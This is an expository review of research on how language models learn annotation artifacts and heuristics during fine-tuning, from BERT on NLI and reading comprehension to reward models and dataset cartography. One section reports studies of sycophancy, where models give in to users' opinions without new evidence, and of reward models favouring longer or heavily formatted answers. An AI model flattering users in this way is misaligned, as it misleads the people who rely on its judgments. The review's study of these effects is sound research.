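BERT, trained on SpM-Para with 10% shortcut questions, correctly answered the shortcut version of the question about defections by step 380 (30% of an epoch) and the challenging version at step 630 (50%). This single example fits the claim that models learn easy examples first, but it does not support the claim that they learn hard ones only after accuracy has leveled off.

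### The share of shortcut questions

The final scores are stronger evidence that the share of shortcut questions in training matters. Lai and colleagues trained each model five times at each share, from 0% to 90%. On QWM-Para, BiDAF's F1 on challenging test questions fell from 69% with no shortcut questions in training to 55% with 90%. BERT scored higher overall, but its score on challenging questions also fell as the share rose. Both models showed the same trend on SpM-Para. Scores on shortcut questions changed little.

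Lai and colleagues explain this by the way training works. A model first learns the heuristic because that is the easiest way to lower the loss. If the heuristic answers 90% of the training questions, the few that remain unsolved may not push the model hard enough to learn anything more sophisticated. They present this as a guess, and they measured neither the loss on the unsolved questions nor the size of the updates they cause. (Mathematical work on shrinking gradients makes a similar idea precise.)

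With 90% shortcut questions, about half of BERT's batches of six contain no challenging question. BiDAF's batches of 30 contain three on average, and only about 4% contain none. Yet BiDAF's gap stayed level on both datasets, so a lack of challenging questions in individual batches can't be the whole explanation. If the pressure is too weak, it must be because three questions out of 30 contribute too little to each update, or because a few hundred questions contain too little information to learn from.

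A serious problem with the experiment is that it doesn't separate the effect of adding shortcut questions from the effect of removing challenging ones. The training set always had the same size, so raising the share of shortcut questions from 0% to 90% also cut the number of challenging questions from 6,306 to about 630. BiDAF might have scored 55% after training on those 630 questions alone, in which case the shortcut questions did no harm and the model had too few examples of the harder skill. Lai and colleagues don't report a test of this. Their claim that shortcut questions "hinder" models from learning to reason therefore goes further than their data, which show only that replacing challenging questions with shortcut ones lowers the score.

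Models trained on enough challenging questions also did well on shortcut ones, so the two skills don't seem to conflict.

On QWM-Para, however, both models did much better on shortcut questions even when they had trained only on challenging ones, so part of the gap doesn't come from shortcut questions in the training data. Lai and colleagues suspected that the models were guessing among the candidates of the right type. If the question asks for a date, such a guess is always right when the passage has one date and sometimes right when it has two.

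To prevent such guesses, they built a variant in which the challenging passages contain random people, times and places, so the answer to a *who* question might be "America." In the shortcut passages, they replaced people only with people, dates with dates and places with places, so that a replaced name wasn't itself a cue. After training on challenging questions alone, both models scored about the same on the shortcut and challenging versions, and the gap widened again as the share of shortcut questions rose. This supports their reading of the original result, though the variant has the same problem with the number of challenging questions.

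### Follow-up work on unedited questions

In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) sorted real questions instead of paraphrasing them by machine. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but different pretraining, on SQuAD questions that each of three heuristics solves: look in the first sentence, look in the sentence that best matches the question, or pick the only phrase of the right type. They then tested the models on questions that only one of the heuristics solves, and repeated the experiment with NaturalQuestions, another reading-comprehension dataset.

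Scores on the questions that only the first-sentence heuristic solves rose sharply in the first several hundred steps and stayed above the others throughout. Shinoda and colleagues consider this consistent with Lai and colleagues' result. The other two heuristics closely resemble the ones Lai and colleagues chose, simple matching and question word matching, so those may be among the slower heuristics to learn.

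The heuristic a model relies on most can also change during training. On two multiple-choice datasets, RACE and ReClor, the models at first relied more on word overlap between an option and the text, but by the end they relied more on single words that tend to appear in correct options. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that BERT-like models can already detect overlap after pretraining, while a link between a word and a label takes hundreds of steps to learn.

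Shinoda and colleagues also varied the share of counterexamples in training sets of 4,000 to 5,000 questions. BERT scored equally well on both kinds of question when counterexamples made up 70% of the data for the first-sentence heuristic, 80% for the word-label heuristic and 90% for overlap in multiple-choice questions. For sentence matching and type matching, a gap between the two remained at almost every share. They conclude that heuristics that are easier to learn need fewer counterexamples. As with MNLI-hard, the two kinds of question may also differ in difficulty, so neither a gap nor equal scores can show conclusively whether BERT relies on a heuristic.

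Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023), in *Think Twice*, addressed that objection by measuring the same gaps in people. They split SQuAD questions by seven features, including the number of words shared by question and passage, and compared models with human annotators. Only answer length considerably affected people's performance, so difficulty alone is less likely to explain the models' gaps on the other features.

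### Evidence from larger models

No one appears to have published a repeat of Lai and colleagues' experiments on a larger language model. Mikula and colleagues compared models of different sizes, but only after training, so their results don't show when the models learned the heuristics. Going from the smaller to the larger RoBERTa reduced the gap by an average of only 1.2 points. Flan-T5, which had trained on more than 1,800 tasks including SQuAD, came close to the human level, but T0, another multi-task model, relied on the features more than the models fine-tuned on SQuAD did.

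Studies of prompted models also report shortcuts. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) describes large models that tend to take answers from near the words a passage shares with the question, which is close to simple matching. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024), GPT-4's accuracy fell by 15–35% on an inference test built around negation.

The closest recent evidence about timing comes from questions about videos. In *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned seven models of up to 32 billion parameters with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights and leaves the original weights fixed. The models had to choose the right description of a short clip. Shin and colleagues first removed every question that a model could reliably answer from the text alone.

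After fine-tuning, the models could answer many of the remaining questions without the video. For the 7-billion-parameter model that Shin and colleagues followed most closely, accuracy without the video rose from 19.3% to 49.8%. This accuracy was already far above chance after one epoch, so they conclude that early stopping can't prevent the shortcut. On a differently written test, the same model's accuracy with the video stayed at 61.1%, while its accuracy without the video rose from 21.3% to 38.3%.

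Accuracy with the video also rose during training on the original task, from 49.1% to 89.6%. The full training set has 57,000 questions, so a curve with one point per epoch can't show whether the model learned the patterns in the text before it learned to use the video.

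## Real artifacts followed from checkpoint to checkpoint

An experimenter who plants a cue knows what to look for, but MNLI's own artifacts have to be found first. Du and colleagues had to work out which words predict a label, then whether BERT uses those words, and finally when it learned to use them. Their choices at each step affect how well their results support the claim that BERT learns these artifacts very early.

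### Ranking words by how well they predict a label

To find candidate artifacts, Du and colleagues calculated the local mutual information (LMI) between each word *w* and each label *y*:

LMI(*w*, *y*) = *p*(*w*, *y*) · log( *p*(*y* | *w*) / *p*(*y*) )

Here *p*(*w*, *y*) is the share of all words in the training set that are *w* in an example labeled *y*. The fraction compares how often *w* appears with label *y* to how common that label is overall. Its logarithm measures how strongly the word indicates the label, and the first factor gives more weight to words that often appear with that label.

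The table uses invented counts for a training set of one million words in which each label covers a third of the text. The 48% for *not* matches the share of contradictions among MNLI pairs that contain a negation.

| Word | Occurrences | Share in contradictions | LMI with contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *not* | 10,000 | 48% | 0.00175 |
| *the* | 50,000 | 35% | 0.00085 |
| *unicycle* | 10 | 100% | 0.00001 |

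In this example, *unicycle* predicts contradiction perfectly, but *not* has an LMI about 160 times as high because it is far more common. Even *the*, which is almost useless for predicting the label, scores about 78 times as high as *unicycle*. The top of the ranking is therefore mostly common words that are at least slightly associated with a label. Du and colleagues found stop words, punctuation, numbers and negations there. They call the top 5% of words the "head" of the distribution and treat it as the place where shortcuts are found. But a word like *the* can get into the head just by being frequent, so being in the head is only weak evidence that a word is an artifact.

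LMI also misses every cue that isn't a word, including the overlap between premise and hypothesis. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method for discovering shortcuts automatically. In one part of a benchmark of preferences between AI responses, nine of the method's ten top features for the rejected responses were properties such as length and formatting rather than words.

### Which words BERT uses

Du and colleagues used integrated gradients to estimate how much each word contributed to a prediction. The method moves in small steps from a blank input, in which every word's vector is zero, to the real input, and adds up how strongly the model's output responds to each word along the way.

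In BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, the word that contributed most was in the head in 25.3% of training examples. At least one of the top two words was in the head in 51.3%, and at least one of the top three in 66.0%. On FEVER, a dataset for judging whether evidence supports a claim, the figures were 10.8%, 26.9% and 31.4%. Du and colleagues conclude that the models rely too heavily on words with high LMI.

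This conclusion needs a baseline that they don't give. The head contains 5% of the distinct words, but these tend to be common, so they make up a much larger share of an ordinary sentence. If a word picked at random from an MNLI example were in the head a quarter of the time, the 25.3% would show no preference for the head. There is also little sign that the top position is special, since among the MNLI examples whose top word was outside the head, the second word was in it about 35% of the time.

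The result about position is stronger. On MNLI, the top word was in the hypothesis in 75.8% of entailment examples, 94.6% of contradictions and 96.3% of neutral examples. Hypotheses are usually shorter than their premises, so a random word would be in the hypothesis less than half the time. On FEVER, the top word was in the crowdworker-written claim in 84% to nearly 100% of examples, depending on the label. A model given only the claims scored 67.2%, compared with 85.1% for a model given the claims and the evidence, so the claims contain artifacts that a model can use.

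Du and colleagues computed the contributions only for the layers they added on top of BERT, which take BERT's output vectors as input. BERT has already mixed information from the two sentences by then, so the vector at a hypothesis word can also carry information about the premise. The contributions therefore don't show that BERT ignored the premise.

An artifact word can also score high when the model reasons as intended. One of their illustrations of shortcut learning pairs a premise about a record that "provided an important context" for a legal question with the hypothesis "the record gave no context regarding the legal question." The word *no* is an artifact, but a careful reader would also rely on it, because it makes the hypothesis contradict the premise.

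### The test of whether shortcut examples come first

Du and colleagues gave every MNLI training example a shortcut score and used the scores to split the training set into a "shortcut" half and a "hard" half. They then trained BERT on one half and then the other, without shuffling, and measured validation accuracy ten times during the first epoch. When the shortcut half came first, accuracy rose over the first five measurements and fell over the last five. They infer that a model also learns the shortcut examples first in normal training, where the order is random.

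The experiment can't show whether the model naturally learns shortcut examples before hard ones, because it saw only shortcut examples for the first half of the epoch. The curves do show that training on the shortcut half improves performance more on the validation set, which contains the same artifacts. To find the natural order, an experimenter would have to shuffle the two kinds together and record when the model starts to get each kind right.

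Another problem is that BERT itself may not have been learning. Du and colleagues froze its weights for the first epoch so that the new, randomly initialized layers would not disturb them, and the published curves cover only that epoch. If the sorted runs used the same settings, only the added layers learned. Those layers have about 1.1 million weights, calculated from their dimensions, compared with BERT's 110 million. In that case, the curves show what a small classifier can quickly extract from BERT's pretrained representations, not how fine-tuning changes BERT.

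The added layers may also make the model more likely to rely on shortcuts. They include an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word, whereas most researchers add a single simple layer. Du and colleagues note that their BERT scored lower on HANS than other researchers' versions and suggest that the LSTM is the reason.

The shortcut score also looks like a problem, because it partly measures how early the model settled on an answer. The score is the sum of two parts, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The first part is 1 if either of the example's top two words is in the head, and 0 otherwise. The second part compares the model after the first epoch with the finished model. It is 0 if they predict different labels, and otherwise it is the similarity between their word contributions, which lies between 0 and 1. The claim that shortcut examples are learned early is therefore partly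 true by construction.

For this split, however, the circular part made almost no difference. Before rescaling, every example with a top word in the head scores at least 1, and every other example scores at most 1. Since 51.3% of MNLI examples have such a word, they fill the whole shortcut half. The comparison between the two models only determined which of these examples, 1.3% of the training set, went into the hard half. In effect, Du and colleagues sorted the examples by whether BERT relied on a high-LMI word, which is reasonable.

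The timing is coarse because there were only ten measurements per epoch, the first after about 39,000 examples. In the planted-digit experiment, BERT followed the digit almost perfectly after about 10,000. Du and colleagues also report that shortcut examples were still learned early when they used a different training algorithm, but they give no figures.

Better evidence comes from their second model, which they trained with less certain labels on high-scoring examples. When they based the score only on the comparison between the first-epoch and finished models, accuracy on MNLI-hard rose from 75.4% to 76.5%. When they shuffled the full scores randomly across examples, it fell to 73.7%. The examples on which BERT settles early therefore seem to involve artifacts more than others. The HANS results give less support. Accuracy there rose from 52.2% to 56.4% with the comparison, but it also rose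 to 55.3% with the shuffled scores, so most of the gain did not depend on which examples had high scores.

For the same claim in their later survey, Du and colleagues cite the reading-comprehension work of Lai and colleagues rather than these curves.

### Testing for the heuristic before fine-tuning

A heuristic that appears early in fine-tuning might have been present before fine-tuning began. This is hard to check with the usual method, which adds a new output layer that gives meaningless answers until it has had some training. Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, avoided the problem by turning each example into a fill-in-the-blank question, which a pretrained model can already answer. They put a question mark and a blank between the premise and the hypothesis, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" (entailment),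 "Maybe" (neutral) and "No" (contradiction) in the blank. Fine-tuning then adjusts the existing weights without adding new ones.

They tested the larger version of RoBERTa before any fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on 16 to 512 examples per label, with five random samples of each size. The table compares the two ends of that range. Besides HANS and PAWS, they used the Scramble Test, which contains pairs such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man" and "The man is more cheerful than the woman." Scores are F1 for QQP and PAWS and accuracy for the others.

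| Test set | No fine-tuning | 512 examples per label |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 51.1 | 84.3 |
| HANS | 62.6 | 54.8 |
| QQP | 35.4 | 82.1 |
| PAWS | 51.8 | 29.6 |
| SNLI | 49.7 | 88.1 |
| Scramble Test | 64.7 | 50.1 |

As the samples grew, scores on the ordinary tests rose quickly and scores on the challenge sets declined. The change was clearest on the HANS pairs whose hypothesis rearranges the premise's words, where median accuracy fell below 10% on counterexamples and reached 100% on pairs that fit the heuristic. HANS accuracy also fell in the three other models tested, including the smaller BERT, where it dropped from 55.9% to 50.1%.

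Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa scored 62.6% on HANS, where guessing or always giving the same answer would score only 50%. Its weakness at the task (51.1% on MNLI) therefore doesn't explain why it avoided the overlap heuristic more than the fine-tuned model did. It was using some information about sentence structure that it lost in fine-tuning.

Learning the task did not require that loss. When Utama and colleagues added a penalty for moving the weights far from their pretrained values, the model scored 82.7% on MNLI, 1.6 points below ordinary fine-tuning. It scored 60.2% on HANS, keeping most of its original advantage.

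These experiments also show more precisely than the sorted halves when a model acquires the heuristic. At 512 examples for each of the three labels, the training sample has 1,536 examples, or 0.4% of MNLI, and one epoch takes 192 steps with batches of eight. When Utama and colleagues trained on this sample for different numbers of epochs, accuracy on HANS counterexamples dropped right away and then leveled off. The same happened with only 32 examples per label. When they trained on the smaller sample for as many steps as one epoch on the larger one, HANS accuracy stayed higher than it did with the larger sample. They conclude that the number of examples matters more than the number of steps.

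Their explanation is that a larger sample contains more pairs that support the heuristic and very few that contradict it. But by McCoy and colleagues' counts, 1,536 random MNLI pairs would include only about eight pairs with complete overlap that support the heuristic and about one that contradicts it. A sample of 96 would probably include at most one of each kind. The model must therefore be learning mostly from pairs with partial overlap. It may not need many, if Shinoda and colleagues are right that BERT-like models can already detect overlap after pretraining. Fine-tuning would then only have to link overlap to the label "entailment."

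### Word frequency in larger models

There is evidence that larger models already rely on a different artifact, the relative frequency of verbs, before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning strengthens this reliance. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (Cheng, Wang and Steedman, 2025) compared how common the verbs in premises and hypotheses are in general English. In all four datasets it examined, the verbs in entailed hypotheses were on average more common than those in their premises, while the verbs in hypotheses that weren't entailed were less common.

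This pattern comes partly from language itself, not only from how people built the datasets. "X whispers to Y" entails "X talks to Y," and general verbs like *talk* tend to be more common than specific ones like *whisper*. But a model that only compares frequencies will fail whenever the more specific verb is the more common one.

Cheng and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters for 12 epochs, and tested them on short statements that either fit the frequency pattern or went against it. The scores below are areas under the curve (AUC), where 50 is chance and 100 means the model ranks every entailed pair above every non-entailed pair. Entailment graphs are a large source of automatically extracted inferences between verbs, and RTE is an older inference dataset.

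| Model | Fine-tuning data | Fits the pattern | Goes against it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 74.0 | 61.7 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | MNLI | 72.3 | 58.9 | 13.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | RTE | 74.0 | 57.5 | 16.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Entailment graphs | 85.2 | 62.5 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | None | 73.5 | 65.0 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | MNLI | 74.1 | 61.9 | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | RTE | 73.1 | 61.7 | 11.4 |
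| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Entailment graphs | 80.8 | 62.2 | 18.6 |

Both models had a gap before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on each dataset widened it. The gap grew most with the entailment graphs, where the pattern is strongest. Their entailed hypotheses use verbs that are nearly six times as common as those in the premises, while in MNLI the difference is about 5%. This supports the view that the models learned the pattern from the training data.

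Cheng and colleagues also say that fine-tuning weakens a model's ability to reason against the pattern. That fits the results for MNLI and RTE, where scores on pairs that go against the pattern fell by about three to four points. After training on entailment graphs, though, scores on these pairs changed by less than three points in all four models and rose in two. The gap grew there mainly because the models got much better at the pairs that fit the pattern.

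The models were tested only before and after fine-tuning, so the results don't show whether the gap widened in the first hundred steps or the last epoch. They do rule out the idea that every heuristic starts from nothing when fine-tuning begins. Llama already relied considerably on verb frequency at that point, though RoBERTa's reliance on overlap was weak.

### Reward models and chat models

The closest modern equivalent of an NLI artifact is the length of a chatbot's answer. Developers train a reward model on pairs of responses, one of which people preferred, and then use its scores to train the chatbot. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier work showing that the preferred response is the longer one in 56–63% of pairs in open datasets. Always choosing the longer response is therefore about as reliable as following the weakest planted digit.

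Reward models nonetheless learn to prefer longer responses. Wang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model, Gemma 2, on a public preference dataset and tested it on RM-Bench, which varies the length and formatting of correct and incorrect responses. The model chose correctly in 87.6% of pairs where the correct response was longer or more heavily formatted, but in only 42.4% of pairs where the incorrect response was, which is worse than chance. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) also concludes that standard training magnifies subtle artifacts in preference data. These results come from finished models, so they don't show when the preference for length appears.

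Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, provide some indirect evidence on timing. They rewrote preferred responses to remove surface features such as formatting and wordiness while keeping the content. If the rewrite changed the reward model's judgment of a pair a lot, they gave that pair less weight in training. They then varied when they measured this sensitivity. The table shows the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the RM-Bench pairs where style favors the wrong response.

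| When they measured sensitivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never (ordinary training) | 41.3% |
| Once, before training | 38.5% |
| Once, after a short warmup | 40.2% |
| Repeatedly, at intervals of 20% of training | 44.1% |
| Repeatedly, at intervals of 5% of training | 48.4% |
| Continuously | 50.0% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the poor result in the second row to the model not yet relying on shortcuts before training. The third row is more relevant to timing, because its measurements were taken after a warmup lasting 5% of training and still did slightly more harm than good. If the model's shortcuts had settled by then, a single measurement should have been enough. Apparently, the set of examples where the model relies on style keeps changing. But this is an inference from final accuracy, and fixed weights might do worse for other reasons, such as suppressing the same useful examples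 throughout the run.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, followed a bias, though not an annotation artifact, through the training of reward models, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. When asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, reward models built on Llama tend to favor words about achievement and freedom, and those built on Gemma favor words about love and relationships. Christian and colleagues trained one of each on identical data. The difference between them was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four checkpoints and then stayed roughly constant from about a third of the way through training. So training can also reduce a bias early and then stop reducing it. With batches of 16, the first checkpoint came after 16,000 pairs, too late to show the start of a heuristic learned as fast as BERT learned the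 planted digit.

How quickly a model settles may also depend on how it is trained. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compares a model fine-tuned on example answers with one trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when it produces good answers. The internal features that mattered most in the fine-tuned model were fairly stable from one checkpoint to the next, while those in the reinforcement-learning model kept changing. The comparison covers internal features in general, not artifacts specifically.

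The largest recent checkpoint study, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026), tested 741 checkpoints from 30 open models for sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's opinion without new evidence. Huang and Cai inserted a verdict on a moral question into the conversation as if the model had given it. They then measured how much more often the model changed that verdict after the user disagreed than after a neutral remark.

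Sycophancy was present in most of these models before the last stages of training, although researchers often blame it on the preference data used in those stages. In OLMo 3 7B, for example, the extra rate of changed verdicts rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps, when the developers added instruction-style data late in pretraining. In Apertus 8B, the rate stayed low until fine-tuning on example answers raised it from 10 to 27 points.

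Huang and Cai also recorded which questions made each model give in the most. Pretraining checkpoints predicted little of the final pattern, even in models that already gave in often. The pattern formed mostly during fine-tuning and preference training, and two models trained differently from the same base gave in on different questions. An average can therefore stay level while the examples behind it change. Similarly, a flat accuracy curve on a challenge set would not prove that a model was still failing on the same counterexamples.

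## Dataset cartography: easy, ambiguous and hard examples

Finding out which examples a model has learned, and not only how many, requires tracking each one separately. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) did this for whole training sets in *Dataset Cartography*. After each epoch of fine-tuning, they recorded the probability the model gave to every training example's assigned label. They then sorted the examples into easy-to-learn, ambiguous and hard-to-learn regions. These probabilities measure how well the model fits each example, but they don't show whether it relies on a particular cue to do so.

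### How a data map works

Let *p*ₑ be the probability of the assigned label after epoch *e*, and let *E* be the number of epochs. An example's confidence μ is the mean of these probabilities, and its variability σ is their standard deviation:

μ = (1/*E*) Σ *p*ₑ

σ = √[ (1/*E*) Σ (*p*ₑ − μ)² ]

Both sums run over all epochs. A coarser measure, correctness, is the share of epochs after which the model gives the assigned label the highest probability. Here are three invented examples over five epochs.

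| Invented example | Probability after epochs 1 to 5 | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned at once | .90, .97, .99, .99, .99 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Learned late | .05, .10, .40, .85, .95 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Never learned | .02, .03, .03, .05, .07 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The example learned at once has a correctness of 1, and the one never learned has a correctness of 0. For the one learned late, correctness depends on how the model splits the remaining probability between the other labels after epoch 3. If two other labels get .30 each, the model is right from epoch 3 on and correctness is 0.6. If one of them gets .50, correctness is 0.4.

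A data map plots variability on the horizontal axis and confidence on the vertical axis. Easy-to-learn examples (high confidence, low variability) are at the top left, hard-to-learn examples (low confidence, low variability) are at the bottom left, and ambiguous examples (high variability) are on the right.

Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large for five or six epochs and drew maps for SNLI, MNLI, QNLI and WinoGrande, a dataset in which a model fills the blank in a sentence with one of two candidates. All four maps are shaped like an arch lying on its side, with most examples at the top left. In one easy-to-learn WinoGrande item, a man buys roses instead of carnations because one of the two was more beautiful, and the model has to choose which.

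Part of that shape follows from the fact that, for numbers between 0 and 1, σ can't be larger than √(μ(1 − μ)). An example with confidence near 0 or 1 therefore can't have high variability. The informative part of a map is which examples lie in each region and how many.

An example's position on the map also depends on the random seed. When Swayamdipta and colleagues repeated the WinoGrande run with five seeds, each measure had an average correlation of at least 0.75 between runs. This is high enough to compare large groups of examples, but individual examples can move. Maps from different models look similar, although the same example may fall in different regions.

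### What a map shows about timing

If a model's probability for an example jumps from 0 to 1 during one epoch of a five-epoch run and then stays there, the example's coordinates depend only on when the jump happens.

| Epoch of the jump | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Never | 0.00 | 0.00 |

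From top to bottom, these rows trace the arch. If models learned every example this way and never forgot one, we could tell from an example's confidence when the model learned it, to the nearest epoch, and "ambiguous" would mean "learned partway through the run."

The coordinates can't show whether that is what happened, because the mean and standard deviation ignore the order of the epochs. Reversing the sequence for the example learned late gives .95, .85, .40, .10, .05. The model then starts right and ends wrong, but confidence is still 0.47 and variability is still 0.37. A model that wavers, with .05, .85, .10, .95, .40, gives the same two numbers. Swayamdipta and colleagues describe ambiguous examples as ones on which the model is indecisive, but a model that learns an example steadily in the second half of training isn't indecisive about it. To find out when a model learned an example,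 an experimenter has to keep the whole sequence.

An example's region also depends on how long training lasts. After two epochs, the example learned late has a confidence of 0.075 and a variability of 0.025, which puts it in the hard-to-learn corner next to the example never learned. The example learned at once has a variability of 0.035 at that point, so it would rank as the most ambiguous of the three.

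This may matter less in practice than it does with the invented numbers. Swayamdipta and colleagues report that measurements from shortened runs correlate well with those from full runs, and they plot this for variability on WinoGrande. But the correlation is for the dataset as a whole, so it can be high even if the measurements for the late examples change considerably.

A data map uses measurements taken once per epoch, so it can't show when a model starts using a heuristic. Swayamdipta and colleagues used batches of 96 for MNLI, which puts the first measurement after about 4,090 steps. An example that a model learned from a heuristic at step 100 and one that it learned by reasoning at step 4,000 could have the same coordinates. They suggest recording probabilities every few steps as an alternative, but advise leaving out the first few steps, before training stabilizes, which may be the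 most interesting ones for the present question.

### Why "easy" does not mean "solved by a heuristic"

Swayamdipta and colleagues did not measure artifacts in *Dataset Cartography*. The paper doesn't report how many examples in each region contain negation, high word overlap or any other known cue, so it doesn't show that the easy-to-learn examples fit the heuristics or that the ambiguous and hard-to-learn examples contradict them.

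A model can find an example easy to learn without relying on an annotation artifact. One easy-to-learn contradiction in SNLI has a premise about four musicians playing in the street and the hypothesis "a kid in a car goes through a drive thru." A model could label the pair correctly by understanding both sentences, or by applying a rule that unrelated sentences are contradictions. In either case, it would assign the correct label a high probability from the first epoch on.

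Hard examples are just as mixed. *Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps* (Bishnu and Gondoputro, 2022) examines SNLI examples that were hard for a smaller model to learn. One of the errors it lists pairs a premise about a man standing next to a woman with the hypothesis "Nobody is standing," labeled neutral. The correct label is contradiction, as the rule that negation means contradiction would predict, so the example looks like a counterexample to that rule only because it is mislabeled.

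Rare labels can also make examples hard. *A Novel Cartography-Based Curriculum Learning Method Applied on RoNLI* (Poesina, Caragea and Ionescu, 2024) maps a Romanian inference dataset in which two of the four labels cover less than 7% of the training pairs, and most of the examples with those two labels were hard to learn. Poesina and colleagues take low confidence as a sign of wrong labels, which is plausible because they assigned the training labels automatically. But rarity could also explain the low confidence, since a model has few chances to learn a label it rarely sees.

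A direct test would first find the examples that contain known artifacts and then check where they fall on the map. The map would be a good guide to the word-overlap heuristic in MNLI if nearly all the pairs that support the heuristic were easy-to-learn and nearly all the counterexamples were not. It could still be a poor guide to negation, which has far more counterexamples.

### Training on one region at a time

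Swayamdipta and colleagues used the maps to choose training data. They ranked the examples, kept 33% of them and trained a new RoBERTa-large from scratch. The ambiguous subset has the highest variability and the hard-to-learn subset has the lowest confidence, so an example can be in both. They tested each model on data from a different source:

- WSC, an older set of questions like WinoGrande's
- NLI Diagnostics, 1,105 handmade pairs that cover topics such as logic and word meaning
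- Adversarial SQuAD, which adds distracting sentences to the passages

The table gives accuracy on these tests.

| Training set and test | All data | Random 33% | Hard-to-learn 33% | Ambiguous 33% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, tested on WSC | 86.0% | 85.6% | 87.2% | 87.6% |
| SNLI, tested on NLI Diagnostics | 61.8% | 60.4% | 62.0% | 63.5% |
| MNLI, tested on NLI Diagnostics | 65.0% | 64.6% | 65.3% | 66.9% |
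| QNLI, tested on Adversarial SQuAD | 81.7% | 78.3% | 83.3% | 83.9% |

Training on the ambiguous subset gave the best out-of-distribution score every time, even compared with training on three times as much data. In-distribution accuracy barely changed on SNLI, MNLI and QNLI. On WinoGrande it fell from 79.7% to 78.7%, while training on a random third of the data gave only 73.3%.

Some of these gains are very small. The WSC test has 424 questions, so the 1.6-point advantage over training on all the data is about seven questions. For SNLI and MNLI, the table shows the best of three runs instead of the average, which favors whichever method varies most from run to run. The strongest evidence is from QNLI, where the 2.2-point gain is well over 100 of the 5,324 test examples and the scores are averages of three runs that differed little.

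None of this directly shows that the models relied less on heuristics. NLI Diagnostics and WSC come from different sources than the training data, but they were not designed to defeat one known heuristic, as McCoy and colleagues' HANS was. Adversarial SQuAD comes closest to a challenge set, and selection helped most there.

Swayamdipta and colleagues come closest to testing for artifacts when they compare their ambiguous subset with data chosen by AFLite, an earlier method that removes examples simple linear classifiers can predict. Training on a third of WinoGrande, chosen by AFLite, gave 86.6% on WSC, only one point, or about four questions, below the ambiguous subset. Removing predictable examples therefore worked nearly as well as choosing variable ones. The two methods may have kept many of the same examples, but the paper doesn't report the overlap.

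If the gains do come from weaker heuristics, selection probably produces them by removing examples that support those heuristics. Even if the ambiguous third of MNLI contained all 261 counterexamples to the overlap heuristic, they would make up only 0.2% of it. But if selection also removed nine-tenths of the 2,158 supporting pairs, about 216 would remain, and the heuristic would be wrong more often than right on pairs with complete overlap.

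### Why a model also needs easy examples

Easy examples seem to be the least useful part of a dataset. On WinoGrande, training on the third of examples with the highest confidence gave 69.4% accuracy in-distribution and 83.9% on WSC, both lower than training on a random third. Keeping only the most ambiguous examples might therefore give better results.

Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on the most ambiguous 50%, 33%, 25%, 17%, 10%, 5% and 1% of WinoGrande. Models trained on 25% or more did well on both the validation set and WSC, but those trained on 17% or less performed at chance, even when training was restarted with new random seeds. Random subsets failed only at 1%, so the failure at 17%, which is nearly 6,900 examples, probably wasn't just the usual difficulty of training large models on small datasets.

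Replacing a tenth of the 17% subset, or roughly 690 examples, with easy-to-learn ones allowed the model to learn the task. It then scored higher on the validation set than a model trained on a random 17%. Replacing too many examples made accuracy fall again. Accuracy on WSC was no better than with random data and sometimes worse, so the replacement did not make the model more robust.

Learning easy examples early can therefore help training as well as encourage artifact heuristics. In this experiment, RoBERTa-large did not begin to learn without some easy examples, but with them it also learned from the ambiguous ones. The replacements may have helped because they were clear examples of the real task, or because they contained simple patterns that let the model lower its loss at first. Swayamdipta and colleagues don't distinguish between these explanations, and they report the experiment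 only for WinoGrande.

### Repeating the experiments with other models

Bishnu and Gondoputro repeated part of the work with DistilRoBERTa, a smaller version of RoBERTa, trained on SNLI. They also mixed regions in equal parts, keeping the total at a third of the data. Their results don't measure robustness because the test sets they call out-of-distribution are SNLI's own development and test sets.

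| SNLI training examples | SNLI test accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 89.8% |
| Ambiguous third | 88.9% |
| Half easy, half ambiguous | 88.1% |
| Random third | 87.9% |
| Easy third | 82.9% |
| Hard third | 58.6% |
| Half hard, half ambiguous | 40.2% |

Training on the ambiguous third again beat training on a random third, by about one point. Adding easy examples didn't help, which fits the original finding that a model needs them only when the ambiguous subset is very small. The hard third did far worse than in the original experiment, where RoBERTa-large scored 91.8% on SNLI after training on its own hard-to-learn third.

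Bishnu and Gondoputro suspect wrong labels, which would be more common among the hardest examples. Reversed cues could be another reason. If a model usually treats *nobody* as a sign of contradiction, the examples with *nobody* that it finds hard will mostly have other labels. A new model trained only on those examples would learn the opposite association. Gururangan and colleagues warned of a similar effect from removing contradictions that contain *no*. Bishnu and Gondoputro report one score per subset, so it is unclear how much the results vary between runs.

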